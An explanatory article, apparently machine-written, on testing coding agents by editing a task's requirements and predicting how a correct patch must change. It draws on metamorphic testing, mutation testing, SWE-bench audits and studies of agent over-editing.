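# Testing coding agents by changing a requirement and predicting how the correct patch should change

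## Coding agents, tests and the idea of changing the requirement

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software on request. One way to test one is to give it a task, change one requirement, and check whether the program changes to match. For example, a shop might ship orders of 50 or more free. A programmer would write this rule as one comparison, `total >= 50`. If the shop later ships only orders over 50 free, the comparison becomes `total > 50`. The two programs differ only for an order of exactly 50, which no longer ships free.

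Suppose an agent gets the two versions separately and writes `total >= 50` both times. The first program is right and the second is wrong, but on its own the second looks like an ordinary boundary mistake. Only comparing the two shows that the new wording made no difference to the code. One such pair could be bad luck, but luck becomes a less plausible explanation if the pattern repeats over many pairs. An agent that always writes `total > 50` is even harder to spot, because it gets full marks on the second task without having understood the requirement.

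The change from "50 or more" to "over 50" is a *requirement edit*, a small, deliberate change to a task's stated requirements that alters what a correct program must do. The *original task* and the *edited task* are the task before and after the edit. A *stale solution* is code that an agent writes for the edited task but that still behaves as the original task required.

### Agents, repositories and patches

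A large language model on its own only produces text. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model running in a loop, with access to tools, in pursuit of a goal. The software around the model, known as the harness, first sends it the task description. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as opening a file, searching the code, editing a line or running the tests. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record of the conversation and sends the whole record back. This repeats until the model reports that the task is complete. The loop is simple. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the complete loop of a research prototype called Ark, which is 18 lines of code. How good an agent is depends mostly on the model.

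Developers used earlier tools mainly to complete a line or block of code as they typed. They now give coding agents whole tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug, and some let the agent work with almost no supervision. Robbes and colleagues used traces that agents leave in project files and change records to estimate that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

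Those projects live in repositories. A repository holds a project's files together with the history of changes to them. When somebody finds a bug or wants a new feature, they open an *issue*, a ticket that describes the problem in ordinary language. Whoever fixes it submits a *pull request*, which proposes a set of changes for the project's maintainers to accept or refuse. The changes themselves take the form of a *patch*, a text file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. For the shop, the patch would be two lines long:

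```diff
- free_shipping = total >= 50
+ free_shipping = total > 50
```

### Hidden tests

Checking whether a patch works means applying it and running tests, which are short programs that call the code and compare its results with the correct ones. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, takes both its tasks and its tests from real projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each project's tests before and after applying the human developer's fix and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

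The two runs sort the tests into lists, two of which determine the score. Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it check whether a patch resolves the issue. Tests that pass both times check whether the patch has broken existing behaviour. There are usually many more of these, with a median of 51 per task. An agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests used to score its patch, which are therefore called *hidden tests*. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test on both lists.

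In the shop's repository, a test that must start passing would place an order of exactly 50 and check that delivery is charged. Tests that must keep passing would place orders of 40 and 60 and check that they are treated as before. If no test placed an order of 50, the old code would pass every test, so the results would not show whether the agent had made the change.

Such gaps occur in practice, and so does the opposite fault, where tests reject correct fixes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human engineers screened in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks that one of OpenAI's models did not consistently solve. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the issue never mentioned. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`,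 so a correct fix that gave the function another name failed. OpenAI switched to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation to use it. One of the four main faults was low coverage, where tests check too little of the requested feature and an incomplete fix can pass.

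Scores have meanwhile risen sharply. In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a search program chose which files it could see. By February 2026 the leading score on the Verified subset was 80.9%, and on SWE-Bench Pro the best pass rate climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Current agents can clearly fix many real bugs, but it is less clear how much any one success depends on the text of the issue. The projects and their fixes are public, so a model may have seen both in training. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after the start of that year and found little difference for most models, which suggested the problem was small. The 2026 audit found much stronger evidence of this exposure. Given a short snippet of one issue, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the human developer had added, and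 OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem statement, for some tasks.

An agent that correctly patches a well-known issue may therefore have worked out the fix from the issue's text or recalled it from memory. The hidden tests cannot distinguish between the two because both lead to the same code. Changing the requirement can, at least in principle, reveal which occurred, because the remembered fix is then wrong.

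### Testing without an answer key

All these tests depend on somebody knowing the right result. In SWE-bench, the human developer's fix supplies it. Whatever decides whether a program's output is right is called a *test oracle*, and software engineers have long complained that many programs have no practical one. In a technical report, *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu gave the example of a program meant to find the shortest route between two points in a large network. It is easy to check that the route it returns exists, but checking that no shorter one exists means solving the whole problem again.

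They got around this *oracle problem* by running the program again on a related input and comparing the two results. If the links in the network work in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest from y to x. If the program returns 34 one way and 31 the other, the tester can tell that it contains a fault without knowing the true distance. Chen and colleagues named the method *metamorphic testing* because new test cases evolve out of old ones. They had noticed that testers usually discard a test once the program passes it, although a passed test is a good starting point for the next one.

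The rule that links the two runs is a *metamorphic relation*. The textbook example is the sine function, for which sin(x) = sin(180° − x). A tester who doesn't know the sine of 37° can still check that a program returns the same number for 37° and 143°. If the numbers differ, at least one is wrong. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Chen co-wrote, defines a metamorphic relation as a condition on two or more inputs and their outputs, taken together, that holds whenever the program is correct. Breaking the relation proves that the program has a fault, but satisfying it proves little, since a program that returned 0.5 for every angle would also pass.

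That broken program ignores its input, so it satisfies any relation that only requires two outputs to be equal. A relation that requires the outputs to differ exposes it. For example, the sine function also obeys sin(x + 180°) = −sin(x), so a program that returns 0.5 for 37° must return −0.5 for 217°. The only program that returns the same number for every input and still passes this check is the one that always returns zero.

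Relations of the second kind are as old as the method. One example in the 1998 report concerns a program that solves systems of linear equations. Changing the order of the equations must leave the solution as it was. Swapping two columns of coefficients must make the corresponding two unknowns trade values. With small numbers:

- x + 2y = 5 and 3x + y = 5 have the solution x = 1, y = 2.
- 2x + y = 5 and x + 3y = 5, with the columns swapped, have the solution x = 2, y = 1.

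A program that answered x = 1, y = 2 to both would fail because its answer should have changed. *Metamorphic Testing of Transpilers via Mutation Consistency of Programs* (2026) applies the same idea to translating programs from one programming language to another. Each relation pairs a small change to the input program with a list of what must stay equal in the translated program and what must differ.

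The shipping example follows the same pattern, with the agent as the system under test, the requirement as its input and a program as its output. The tester has the extra step of running that program. When the requirement changes from "50 or more" to "over 50", the agent's two programs must give different results for an order of exactly 50 and matching results for every other order.

### Why most tests of code models look for sameness

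Researchers have applied metamorphic testing to AI models for code many times, nearly always with relations of the first kind. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies published between 2019 and September 2024 and counted 121 different ways of altering a program before showing it to a model. The most common was renaming variables and functions, used in 86.5% of the studies, followed by inserting code that never affects the result, used in 64.5%. Such changes don't affect the program's behaviour, so the model's answer should stay the same. All 45 studies used the method to measure robustness, meaning how consistent a model's answers are under such changes.

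That unanimity is partly due to the review's rules, which excluded work that changed the meaning of the code. The research it covers is also somewhat removed from today's agents. The most common tasks were detecting duplicate code and predicting function names, and the most common model was CodeBERT. Asgari and colleagues list code generation among the tasks that still need this kind of testing.

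The newer survey by Zheng and colleagues covers 93 studies up to April 2026 and has no such exclusion. It explicitly allows for relations under which the output should "predictably change", and it finds a few. In one study, researchers changed the behaviour of a piece of code and checked whether a model updated its summary. METAL, a framework for testing language models, includes relations under which the output should differ after a change of meaning. But for writing and repairing code, the survey still describes the method in terms of transformations that preserve meaning.

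There are decent reasons for the preference. As *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) puts it, such changes allow controlled alterations while the program's behaviour stays put. They are also cheap, since the right answer to the altered task is the right answer to the old one and nobody has to work out a new one. (Even this needs some care. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of defect-detection tools which found that many publicly shared "meaning-preserving" transformations do in fact change what the code does.)

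These tests cannot catch an agent that ignores meaning. Let A(r) be the program that agent A produces from requirement r, and let r\* be a rewording of r. The usual test checks that A(r) and A(r\*) behave alike. An agent that produces one fixed program for anything resembling r will pass for every rewording, just as the program that always returned 0.5 passed the first sine test. It correctly writes `total >= 50` whether it is told that orders of at least 50 ship free, that delivery costs nothing from 50 upwards, or that free shipping starts at 50. But if the requirement changes to "over 50", it still writes `total >= 50`, which is now wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar problem in tests for factual errors, where a model that repeats the same false statement under every phrasing passes a consistency check.

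Tests where the correct patch should stay the same are still useful alongside requirement edits. If an agent fails when the shop only rephrases its old rule, a wrong answer to the new rule may have nothing to do with the change from "50 or more" to "over 50". A *rewording control*, which rephrases the rule without changing its meaning, measures how much of the failure comes from wording alone.

When testers change a requirement, they must work out in advance where the new program should behave differently from the old one and where it should behave the same. Rewording a task does not require this, because the original answer still applies. In the shop example, this prediction takes a few seconds because the two rules disagree about only one order total.

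## Which edits change what a program must do

An exact definition of a requirement edit needs a little notation. Let Q be the original description and Q′ the edited one, and let R(x) and R′(x) be the sets of results that each accepts for an input x. Q′ is a requirement edit of Q if two conditions hold:

- The two texts are nearly the same.
- For some input x that both tasks permit, each description accepts at least one result, but no result is acceptable under both.

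Such an x is a *discriminating input*, like the shop's order of exactly 50.

The second condition requires more than a difference between R(x) and R′(x). Suppose a task first allows a customer's orders to be listed in any sequence, then requires them newest first. The set of acceptable results has shrunk, but a program that happened to list them newest first is correct both times, so a tester learns nothing from seeing the same code twice.

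The cutoff for calling two descriptions "nearly the same" is a convention. In *Success is in the Details*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) count the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one description into the other, scale the count by length and accept scores up to 0.13. Their original problems average about 210 words, so an edit can rewrite the equivalent of 27 words. The shop's rule is too short to meet this threshold, since "Orders of 50 or more ship free" and "Orders over 50 ship free" differ in about a third of their characters. The same edit inside a 200-word ticket would pass easily. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses a narrower rule, under which an edit must replace a single value in place. Changing "48" to "48 of her closest friends" fails because it adds to the value instead of replacing it.

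### The main kinds

| Kind | Original | Edited | Code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Orders of 50 or more ship free | Orders over 50 ship free | `total >= 50` → `total > 50` |
| Error handling | If the postcode is missing, charge the standard rate | If the postcode is missing, raise an error | `return STANDARD` → `raise ValueError` |
| Default value | Gift-wrap parcels only if the customer asks | Gift-wrap parcels unless the customer declines | `wrap=False` → `wrap=True` |
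| Sort order or objective | List the five largest orders | List the five smallest orders | `nlargest(5, orders)` → `nsmallest(5, orders)` |
| Operator | Members who also spend 100 get a gift | Members, and anyone who spends 100, get a gift | `member and total >= 100` → `member or total >= 100` |
| Constant | Accept returns for 30 days | Accept returns for 14 days | `days <= 30` → `days <= 14` |
| Order of operations | Deduct the 10 voucher, then take off 20% | Take off 20%, then deduct the 10 voucher | `(total - 10) * 0.8` → `total * 0.8 - 10` |
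| Added constraint | Customers may use a voucher code | Customers may use a voucher code once | `valid(code)` → `valid(code) and code not in used` |

These edits are all about the same size on the page, but some affect far more inputs than others. The boundary edit affects a single order total. The new returns period affects parcels returned between day 15 and day 30, and replacing `and` with `or` affects customers who meet exactly one of the two conditions. Reordering the discount affects everyone with a voucher. The price changes from 0.8 × total − 8 to 0.8 × total − 10, so each of these customers pays 2 less. Almost every list changes if the program must return the smallest orders instead of the largest. Each of the other three edits matters in only one situation: a missing postcode, a customer who says nothing about gift wrap, or a second attempt to use the same code.

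Removing a constraint can also change what a program must do. If the shop drops the limit of one use per voucher code, a second use must now succeed, so the old program is wrong. But if the shop only stops requiring a list to be sorted, the old program is still correct, so the change is not a requirement edit.

*Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) groups edits differently, sorting 1,518 edited tasks into eight named types and a remainder. Five of the types match the table: constraints, constants, single operators, the order of operations, and reversals such as `max` to `min`. The other three are swapping one function for another (`sum` for `max`, or standard deviation for variance), changing the data before the main step, such as by ignoring capitalization, and adding or removing a whole stage of processing. There is no separate type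 for error handling or default values. The types can also overlap. Changing `>=` to `>` swaps an operator, but it also changes a bound, which Zhang and colleagues count as a constraint, so any tally by type depends partly on who labelled the edits.

### Mutating code and mutating specifications

The last column of the table will look familiar to anyone who has used *mutation testing*, a way to check how good a set of tests is. *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman, 2011) traces the method back to a student paper from 1971. A tool makes many copies of a working program, called *mutants*, each with one small deliberate fault. The rules for making them are *mutation operators*. The tool then runs the tests on every mutant. A test "kills" a mutant if it gives a different result than it gave on the original program. If a mutant survives every test, the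 tester may need to add another. The score is the share of mutants killed, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original.

The mutation operators have changed little over the years. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) lists swaps of `+` with `-`, `and` with `or`, `==` with `!=`, and `<` with `>=`. Swapping `<` with `>=` reverses the comparison for every input, so nearly any test would detect it. Changing `<` to `<=` is much harder to detect. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a date checker that wrongly rejects day 1 after this change. Tests written by language models tended to use day 0, or day 2 and later, and missed the fault.

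Mutation testing keeps the requirement fixed and deliberately makes the program wrong. A requirement edit instead makes the altered program correct and the original wrong. Zhang and colleagues created their tasks by first changing one element of a correct program and then rewriting the description to match.

Requirement edits also cover a wider range of changes than the standard mutation operators. Tip, Bell and Schäfer (2025) explain in *LLMorpheus* that the usual tools replace constants and operators, alter conditions and delete statements, but rarely replace one function call with another because there would be too many possible mutants. Their own tool has a language model propose the faults instead. One of its suggestions was to round a number instead of taking its absolute value. Changing a single word in a requirement can call for a similar replacement, for example by asking for the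 largest order instead of the total.

Testers can also mutate the specification and leave the program unchanged. Jia and Harman credit this idea to work by Gopal and Budd in 1983. Budd and Gopal (1985), in *Program Testing by Specification Mutation*, applied it to specifications in predicate calculus, a notation of formal logic. The shop's specification might state that delivery is free if and only if the total is at least 50. The tester changes "at least 50" to "over 50" and runs the unchanged program on the existing tests. The program's results for orders of 40 and 60 satisfy both versions. Its result for an order of 50 contradicts the altered version and kills the mutant, which shows that the tests cover the boundary. The specification changes as it would in a requirement edit, but nobody writes a new program, and the tester learns about the tests.

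*Mutation Operators for Specifications* (Black, Okun and Yesha, 2000) defines a fuller set of operators. One changes the condition "water pressure is below 100" to "water pressure is at most 100". Others delete a condition, negate an expression or swap one logical connective for another. The paper also states that a test can detect such a change exactly when it makes P ⊕ P′ true, where P is the original condition, P′ is the altered one, and ⊕ means that exactly one of the two holds. For the shop, (total ≥ 50) ⊕ (total > 50) is true only when the total is 50.

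Many small changes to a specification don't change what a program must do. Black and colleagues made 405 altered versions of a specification for a cruise control system by replacing one variable or constant at a time. They then used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, to look for behaviour that contradicted each version. It found a counterexample for only 152 of them.

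The terminology has since become inconsistent. *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025) uses "specification mutation" for rewordings that keep the meaning, which makes them rewording controls. "Counterfactual" also has two meanings. Luo and colleagues use it for a problem whose answers differ from the original's, while *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) uses it for a problem with a new story and the same solution, such as counting tools instead of books on a shelf.

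### Different words, same behaviour

Changing "at least 18" to "over 17" changes what a program must do only if the task permits fractional ages. For ages in whole years, `age >= 18` and `age > 17` agree on every input. If the program calculates exact ages from dates of birth, someone aged seventeen and a half satisfies only the second condition. The sentence that specifies which ages are permitted may be several paragraphs away from the one that changed.

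Luo and colleagues used a puzzle in which three cards with the letters a, b and c lie in a row, and the program must decide whether at most one move can put them in the order abc. In the original, a move swaps any two cards. One rewritten version lets the player reverse any run of neighbouring cards, and another only allows swapping two adjacent cards.

| Starting row | Swap any two | Reverse any run | Swap two adjacent |
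|---|---|---|---|
| abc | yes | yes | yes |
| acb | yes | yes | yes |
| bac | yes | yes | yes |
| bca | no | no | no |
| cab | no | no | no |
| cba | yes | yes | **no** |

The "reverse" version has the same answers as the original throughout, although it reads like a different puzzle, because reversing two cards swaps neighbours and reversing all three swaps the outer pair. Adding the word "adjacent" changes the answer for cba, although it looks like a smaller edit. Luo and colleagues had competitive programmers sort the rewritten problems by hand, labelling problems of the first kind "Robust" and those of the second "CTF", for counterfactual.

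Anyone can check all six possible inputs, but no such shortcut exists for programs in general. Mutation testing has the same difficulty with *equivalent mutants*, which differ from the original program in their text but never in their output. Jia and Harman point out that no tool can detect all of them, because whether two programs behave alike is undecidable. Tip and colleagues examined a sample of surviving mutants from one language model by hand and found that 20% were equivalent to the original code and 78% behaved differently.

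A rewording can also change a requirement's meaning by accident. *SPARK* (2026) had GPT-4o reword programming problems in ways that were supposed to preserve their meaning. The rewordings did so 96.4% of the time on average, but just under 80% of the time when GPT-4o turned statements into questions. A tester who used those questions as a rewording control would have an unintended edit, or a broken task, in about one case out of five.

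Whether a new default value changes what a program must do depends on whether "the program" means one function or the whole application. Suppose the shop has a function `pack(order, wrap=False)` and the new rule makes `wrap=True` the default. For the function, this is a requirement edit, and any call that leaves out `wrap` is a discriminating input. But if the shop's website makes every customer choose yes or no, each call passes the argument explicitly and the shop as a whole behaves as before. If every test also passes `wrap` explicitly, the old code will pass them all.

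Examples in the text can also invalidate an edit. The card puzzle includes a sample listing all six rows and their answers. If an editor inserts "adjacent" but doesn't update the sample, the rule requires "no" for cba while the sample still requires "yes". No program can satisfy both, so R′(cba) is empty and the pair fails the definition. An agent that returns the old solution has still followed part of the text. Luo and colleagues asked annotators to correct faulty samples and to label a problem "Bad" if it contained a real conflict.

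### Small edits and large changes to the solution

The definition doesn't limit how much the code must change. The shop's edit alters one comparison, from `>=` to `>`. Luo and colleagues wanted larger code changes, so among edits with similar wording they favoured those whose solutions differed most. On their measure, which compares numerical representations of the two programs, the shop's edit would probably score close to zero, even though it fits the definition.

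In the main example, the original task is to add one to a single number in a list so that the product of the whole list is as large as possible. The best choice is always the smallest number. For 2, 3 and 4, that gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36, while adding one to the 4 gives only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The edited task is to double one number instead. The product is then 48 whichever number the program doubles, so the program no longer needs to find the smallest.

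Luo and colleagues describe this as changing the underlying logic entirely. The reasoning does change that much, but the code may not. A programmer who keeps the old solution and replaces `+= 1` with `*= 2` still gets the right answer, since doubling the smallest number is as good as doubling any other. A test input whose smallest number is 1 also can't distinguish the two tasks, because adding one and doubling both give 2.

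Some one-word changes make a problem much harder to solve. Programmers have fast, standard methods for finding the shortest route between two points in a network. Those methods no longer work if "shortest" becomes "longest" and the route can't visit any point twice. The new problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method. An agent that fails after an edit like this may well have noticed the new word but been unable to solve the new problem.

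Sometimes a small edit to the requirement needs only a small change to the code, but the agent must know or work out something the task doesn't state. One of Zhang and colleagues' edits replaces "decagonal" with "dodecagonal" in a task about figurate numbers, which count the dots in nested polygons. The formula changes from 4n² − 3n to 5n² − 4n, so the third number in the sequence goes from 27 to 33. Only two constants change, but the task mentions neither, so the agent has to know or derive the formula for twelve-sided figures. A test that checked only the first number would miss the edit, because both sequences begin with 1.

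### Deletions and vague wording

All these edits replace one definite requirement with another, whereas deleting a requirement leaves some of the program's behavior unspecified. If "Orders over 50 ship free" becomes "Large orders ship free", the text no longer specifies whether an order of 50 or 500 ships free. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) studies such deletions. It removes thresholds, ordering rules, input conditions, edge cases and error-handling instructions, which are much the same details that requirement edits alter.

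Vague wording has a similar effect without removing any explicit rule. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) treats it as a separate defect, such as replacing "sort" with "arrange" or "insert" with "put". A program that must arrange orders by date could reasonably put the oldest first, put the newest first or group them by month. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) likewise separates incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory descriptions.

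Deleting a detail from a requirement or making it vaguer usually enlarges R′(x), the set of results the edited requirement allows for input x, and the old result normally remains in that set. For example, an agent that writes `total >= 50` for "Large orders ship free" has made a choice the text allows, so a tester cannot mark it as a stale solution.

A few deletions work as edits because a convention determines how programmers read the shortened requirement. If "sort the prices in descending order" becomes "sort the prices", most programmers would expect the lowest price first, which is also the default for Python's `sort`. But that expectation comes from custom, so a tester who fails an agent for keeping the descending order is enforcing a rule that the task doesn't state.

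## What can be predicted about the correct patch

A tester who changes a requirement from "50 or more" to "over 50" can predict how a correct patch must change the program. This *expected patch difference* could describe the patch's text, the program's syntax tree or the program's behaviour. Text and syntax trees are poor oracles because programmers can make the same correct change in many ways. Behaviour is a much better oracle, as long as the tester knows which inputs the edit affects.

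### The text and the syntax tree

For the shop, the obvious prediction is that `total >= 50` becomes `total > 50`. But if prices are in whole cents, all four of these lines are correct:

```python
free_shipping = total > 50
free_shipping = 50 < total
free_shipping = not total <= 50
free_shipping = total >= 50.01
```

A tester who accepted only the first line would reject three correct patches. Real patches vary even more. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. In a subset of 133 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, only 15 were identical to the developer's patch, ignoring comments.

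Comparing text can also miss a stale solution. These two lines look nothing like the old code, but they still ship an order of exactly 50 free:

```python
FREE_FROM = 50
free_shipping = not total < FREE_FROM
```

A *syntax tree* is the structure that a compiler or interpreter builds from code before running it. The tree for `total > 50` has a comparison at the top, with `total`, the "greater than" sign and 50 below it. Comparing trees ignores differences in spacing and comments, but each of the four correct lines still has its own tree. A rule could treat `50 < total` and `total > 50` as equal, but no list of such rules would cover every pair of programs that behave alike.

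Work on bug fixing suggests that a small requirement edit need not lead to a small patch. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small faults into each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to repair them. Undoing the faults never required changing more than two lines. In one function, a boundary was off by one, and a one-line change fixed it. GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and code to resample a curve. Both repairs passed all five tests.

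The faults that led to the most unnecessary editing involved list slices, list positions, sort order and comparisons, which are also common targets for requirement edits. When the prompt asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average amount of unnecessary editing fell by a third for the same faults. The repairs ranked in much the same order whether unnecessary editing was measured on syntax trees or on text.

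A large patch does not always contain unnecessary edits. Zhu and colleagues audited 100 of the largest repairs that had passed their tests. Of the cases they could decide, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

### How much of a patch does the task need?

Removing part of a patch and rerunning the tests is a more direct way to check whether that part matters. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) did this with 7,660 successful patches from 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. All the models ran in the same agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI. 6,728 of the patches were for SWE-bench Verified, and 932 were for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

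The researchers split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They undid one block at a time, leaving the others in place, and reran the task's tests. If the tests failed without a block, they counted that block as needed. They graded the human developers' patches the same way.

In one example, a function called `parse_date` should return `None` for an empty string but raises an error instead. A hypothetical agent submits a patch with four blocks of changes: the fix, an extra type check, a renamed variable and a leftover debugging message. The test fails only when the fix is undone, so only one of the four blocks is needed.

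On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits, code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments or formatting 5%. On DeepSWE, where the tasks add whole features, code made up 58% of the extra edits.

Agents' and developers' patches contained about the same share of necessary code. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% for developers. On DeepSWE, the figures were 79.7% and 78.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers, while three Gemini Flash models left more. Few of the agents' unneeded blocks were debugging leftovers like the one in the illustration. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded blocks while making the fix.

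These figures depend on the benchmark's tests, which miss a good deal. Judged by those tests, a third of the developers' own code blocks were also unneeded. Goel and colleagues therefore had a language model write small scripts that called the changed code, and ran them on the agent's patch, the same patch without the block in question, and the developer's patch. In 89% of 3,559 cases, removing an "unneeded" block changed what the program did, for example by making it raise an error on some nearby input. In 35.5% of cases, the developer's patch had the same effect as the block, so the block was useful in a way the tests had missed. In 44.6% of cases, the developer's patch behaved like the agent's patch without the block, so the agent had changed something nobody had asked for.

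If the useful blocks count as needed, developers move ahead of agents, at 97.0% to 92.5%. But this count favours developers because it uses their patches as the standard, so any developer's block that affects the scripts' results automatically agrees with it. If every block that changes behaviour counts as needed, agents are slightly ahead again, at 97.8%. Whether agents appear to over-edit therefore depends on how the researcher checks behaviour.

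To predict the smallest correct patch, a tester would have to search through combinations of edits, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Goel and colleagues test only whether any single block can be removed, which can mislead when two blocks do the same job. If two checks both catch a missing date, undoing either one leaves the tests passing, so both count as unneeded even though the program needs one of them.

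### The difference in behaviour

Let f(x) be the result that the original task requires for an input x, and g(x) the result that the edited task requires. D is the set of inputs on which they differ:

D = {x : f(x) ≠ g(x)}

The discriminating inputs, D, are the permitted inputs x for which f(x) and g(x) differ. A correct old program returns f(x) for every permitted input, and a correct new program returns g(x). The two programs therefore return different outputs on D and the same outputs on all other permitted inputs, even if the agent writes the second program from scratch.

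The definition assumes that each input has one correct result. Suppose the shop wants a list of its five largest orders and two orders tie for fifth place. Two correct programs could list different orders even if the task has not changed. The tester must then check whether a result belongs to the set R′(x) of acceptable results, instead of comparing it with a single g(x).

*Software Change Contracts* (Yi, Qi and colleagues, 2014) formalises this idea for changes that human programmers make to Java code. Its contracts specify when a method's behaviour should change and how the new output should relate to the old one. For example, a contract might require that whenever the input is positive, the new output is the old output plus one. For all other inputs the two versions should agree, and a difference indicates a *regression*, where the change has broken something that used to work. Without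 a contract, a tester who sees two different outputs can't easily tell whether the difference is intended or a regression.

More recent work on testing uses the same distinction. *Mokav* (2024) calls an input on which two versions of a program give different outputs a "difference exposing test". In *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), agents write tests for code that has changed, and a new test succeeds only if it passes on the new version and fails on the old one. In one task, a Java function that used to check whether a whole text matched a pattern now checks whether any part of it does. D consists of texts that contain a match but do not match as a whole. Texts that match completely or not at all give the same result in both versions.

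Some requirements don't affect a program's output, so changing them leaves D empty. For example, if the shop wants the same delivery charges but a program that uses less memory, f and g are identical. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) proves a limit on what output tests can establish about such requirements. Suppose an agent is equally likely to write any of four programs that return the right results, and only one of them uses little enough memory. However many output tests a program passes, the chance that it is the acceptable one never rises above one in four.

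### An inclusive limit

Suppose the shop's order totals run from 0 to 100.00 in steps of one cent. There are 10,001 possible totals, and D contains just one of them, 50.00. If a tester picks 100 totals at random, the chance of including 50.00 at least once is

1 − (10,000 / 10,001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

In the other 99% of cases, `total >= 50` and `total > 50` get the same score. A tester would need about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of telling them apart, but a tester who has worked out D needs only one.

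Other edits are much easier to detect. When the returns period falls from 30 days to 14, D contains days 15 to 30. If the tests draw days at random from 0 to 60, about one in four is in D, and ten tests have a 95% chance of including at least one such day.

In a real project, the test must also reach the changed code. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) presents a tool that has a language model write tests for a code change. The tool gives the model instructions for calling the changed function and a list of the changed lines that no test has run yet. It found differences in behaviour in 350 of 439 pull requests from four Python projects. An earlier tool, Testora, found differences in 277, although it wrote more than four times as many tests. For example, Testora missed a one-line change in Keras, a machine-learning library, because all of its tests imported the function incorrectly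 and crashed before reaching that line.

### An error rule

The original rule for missing postcodes is to charge the standard rate, and the edited rule is to raise an error. D contains every order without a postcode, but the tester has to decide what counts as missing. The field might be absent or contain `None`, an empty string or a single space. If the task doesn't say whether a space counts as missing, a test that uses one checks the patch against the tester's own interpretation.

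Here f(x) is a price and g(x) is an error, so the comparison has to cover both. Hu and colleagues count two versions as behaving differently in three situations:

- Both versions finish, but with different outputs.
- Only one version raises an error.
- Both raise errors, but of different types.

They also strip out details such as timestamps and run each test again, discarding it if its result varies from run to run.

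The type of error matters if the task specifies one. Suppose the new rule requires a `ValueError` when the postcode is missing. An agent might fail to handle that case and write code that tries to convert `None` to capital letters, which raises an `AttributeError`. The result has changed from a price to an error, but only by accident, and the program still doesn't follow the new rule.

The size of D also depends on which part of the program the tester examines. For the function that prices one order, D contains only orders without a postcode. For a nightly job that prices 200 orders in a row and stops at the first error, D contains every batch with at least one missing postcode. If one order in a thousand lacks a postcode, D contains about 18% of batches, and the orders left unpriced will mostly have valid postcodes. The shop may want the job to skip the faulty order and continue, but the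 one-sentence edit doesn't specify this.

### A reversed default

When the default in `pack(order, wrap=False)` becomes `wrap=True`, results may change only for calls that leave out `wrap`. All other calls must give the same result as before.

The calls in D may come from parts of the program that the new rule was never meant to cover. Suppose a script that moves stock between the shop's branches also calls `pack(stock)`. The new rule is "Gift-wrap parcels unless the customer declines", but these parcels have no customer. If they should stay unwrapped, changing the default isn't enough, and a correct patch must also change the script:

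```diff
- def pack(order, wrap=False):
+ def pack(order, wrap=True):

- pack(stock)
+ pack(stock, wrap=False)
```

The second change only keeps the script's behaviour the same. A tester who predicted the text of the patch from the new rule would probably leave this change out, and might mistake it for over-editing. Predicting behaviour instead requires the tester to decide beforehand whether stock transfers belong to D.

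Software libraries often create this problem for the programs that use them. *Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries* (Montandon, Silva and colleagues, 2024) found 93 changed defaults in three Python libraries. One was a setting in a scikit-learn classifier. The same script for sorting newsgroup posts by topic had an accuracy of 0.05 on the version before the change and 0.82 on the version after it. Of the programs using scikit-learn, 35% were vulnerable to at least one such change, compared with 21% for Pandas and about 0.1% for NumPy.

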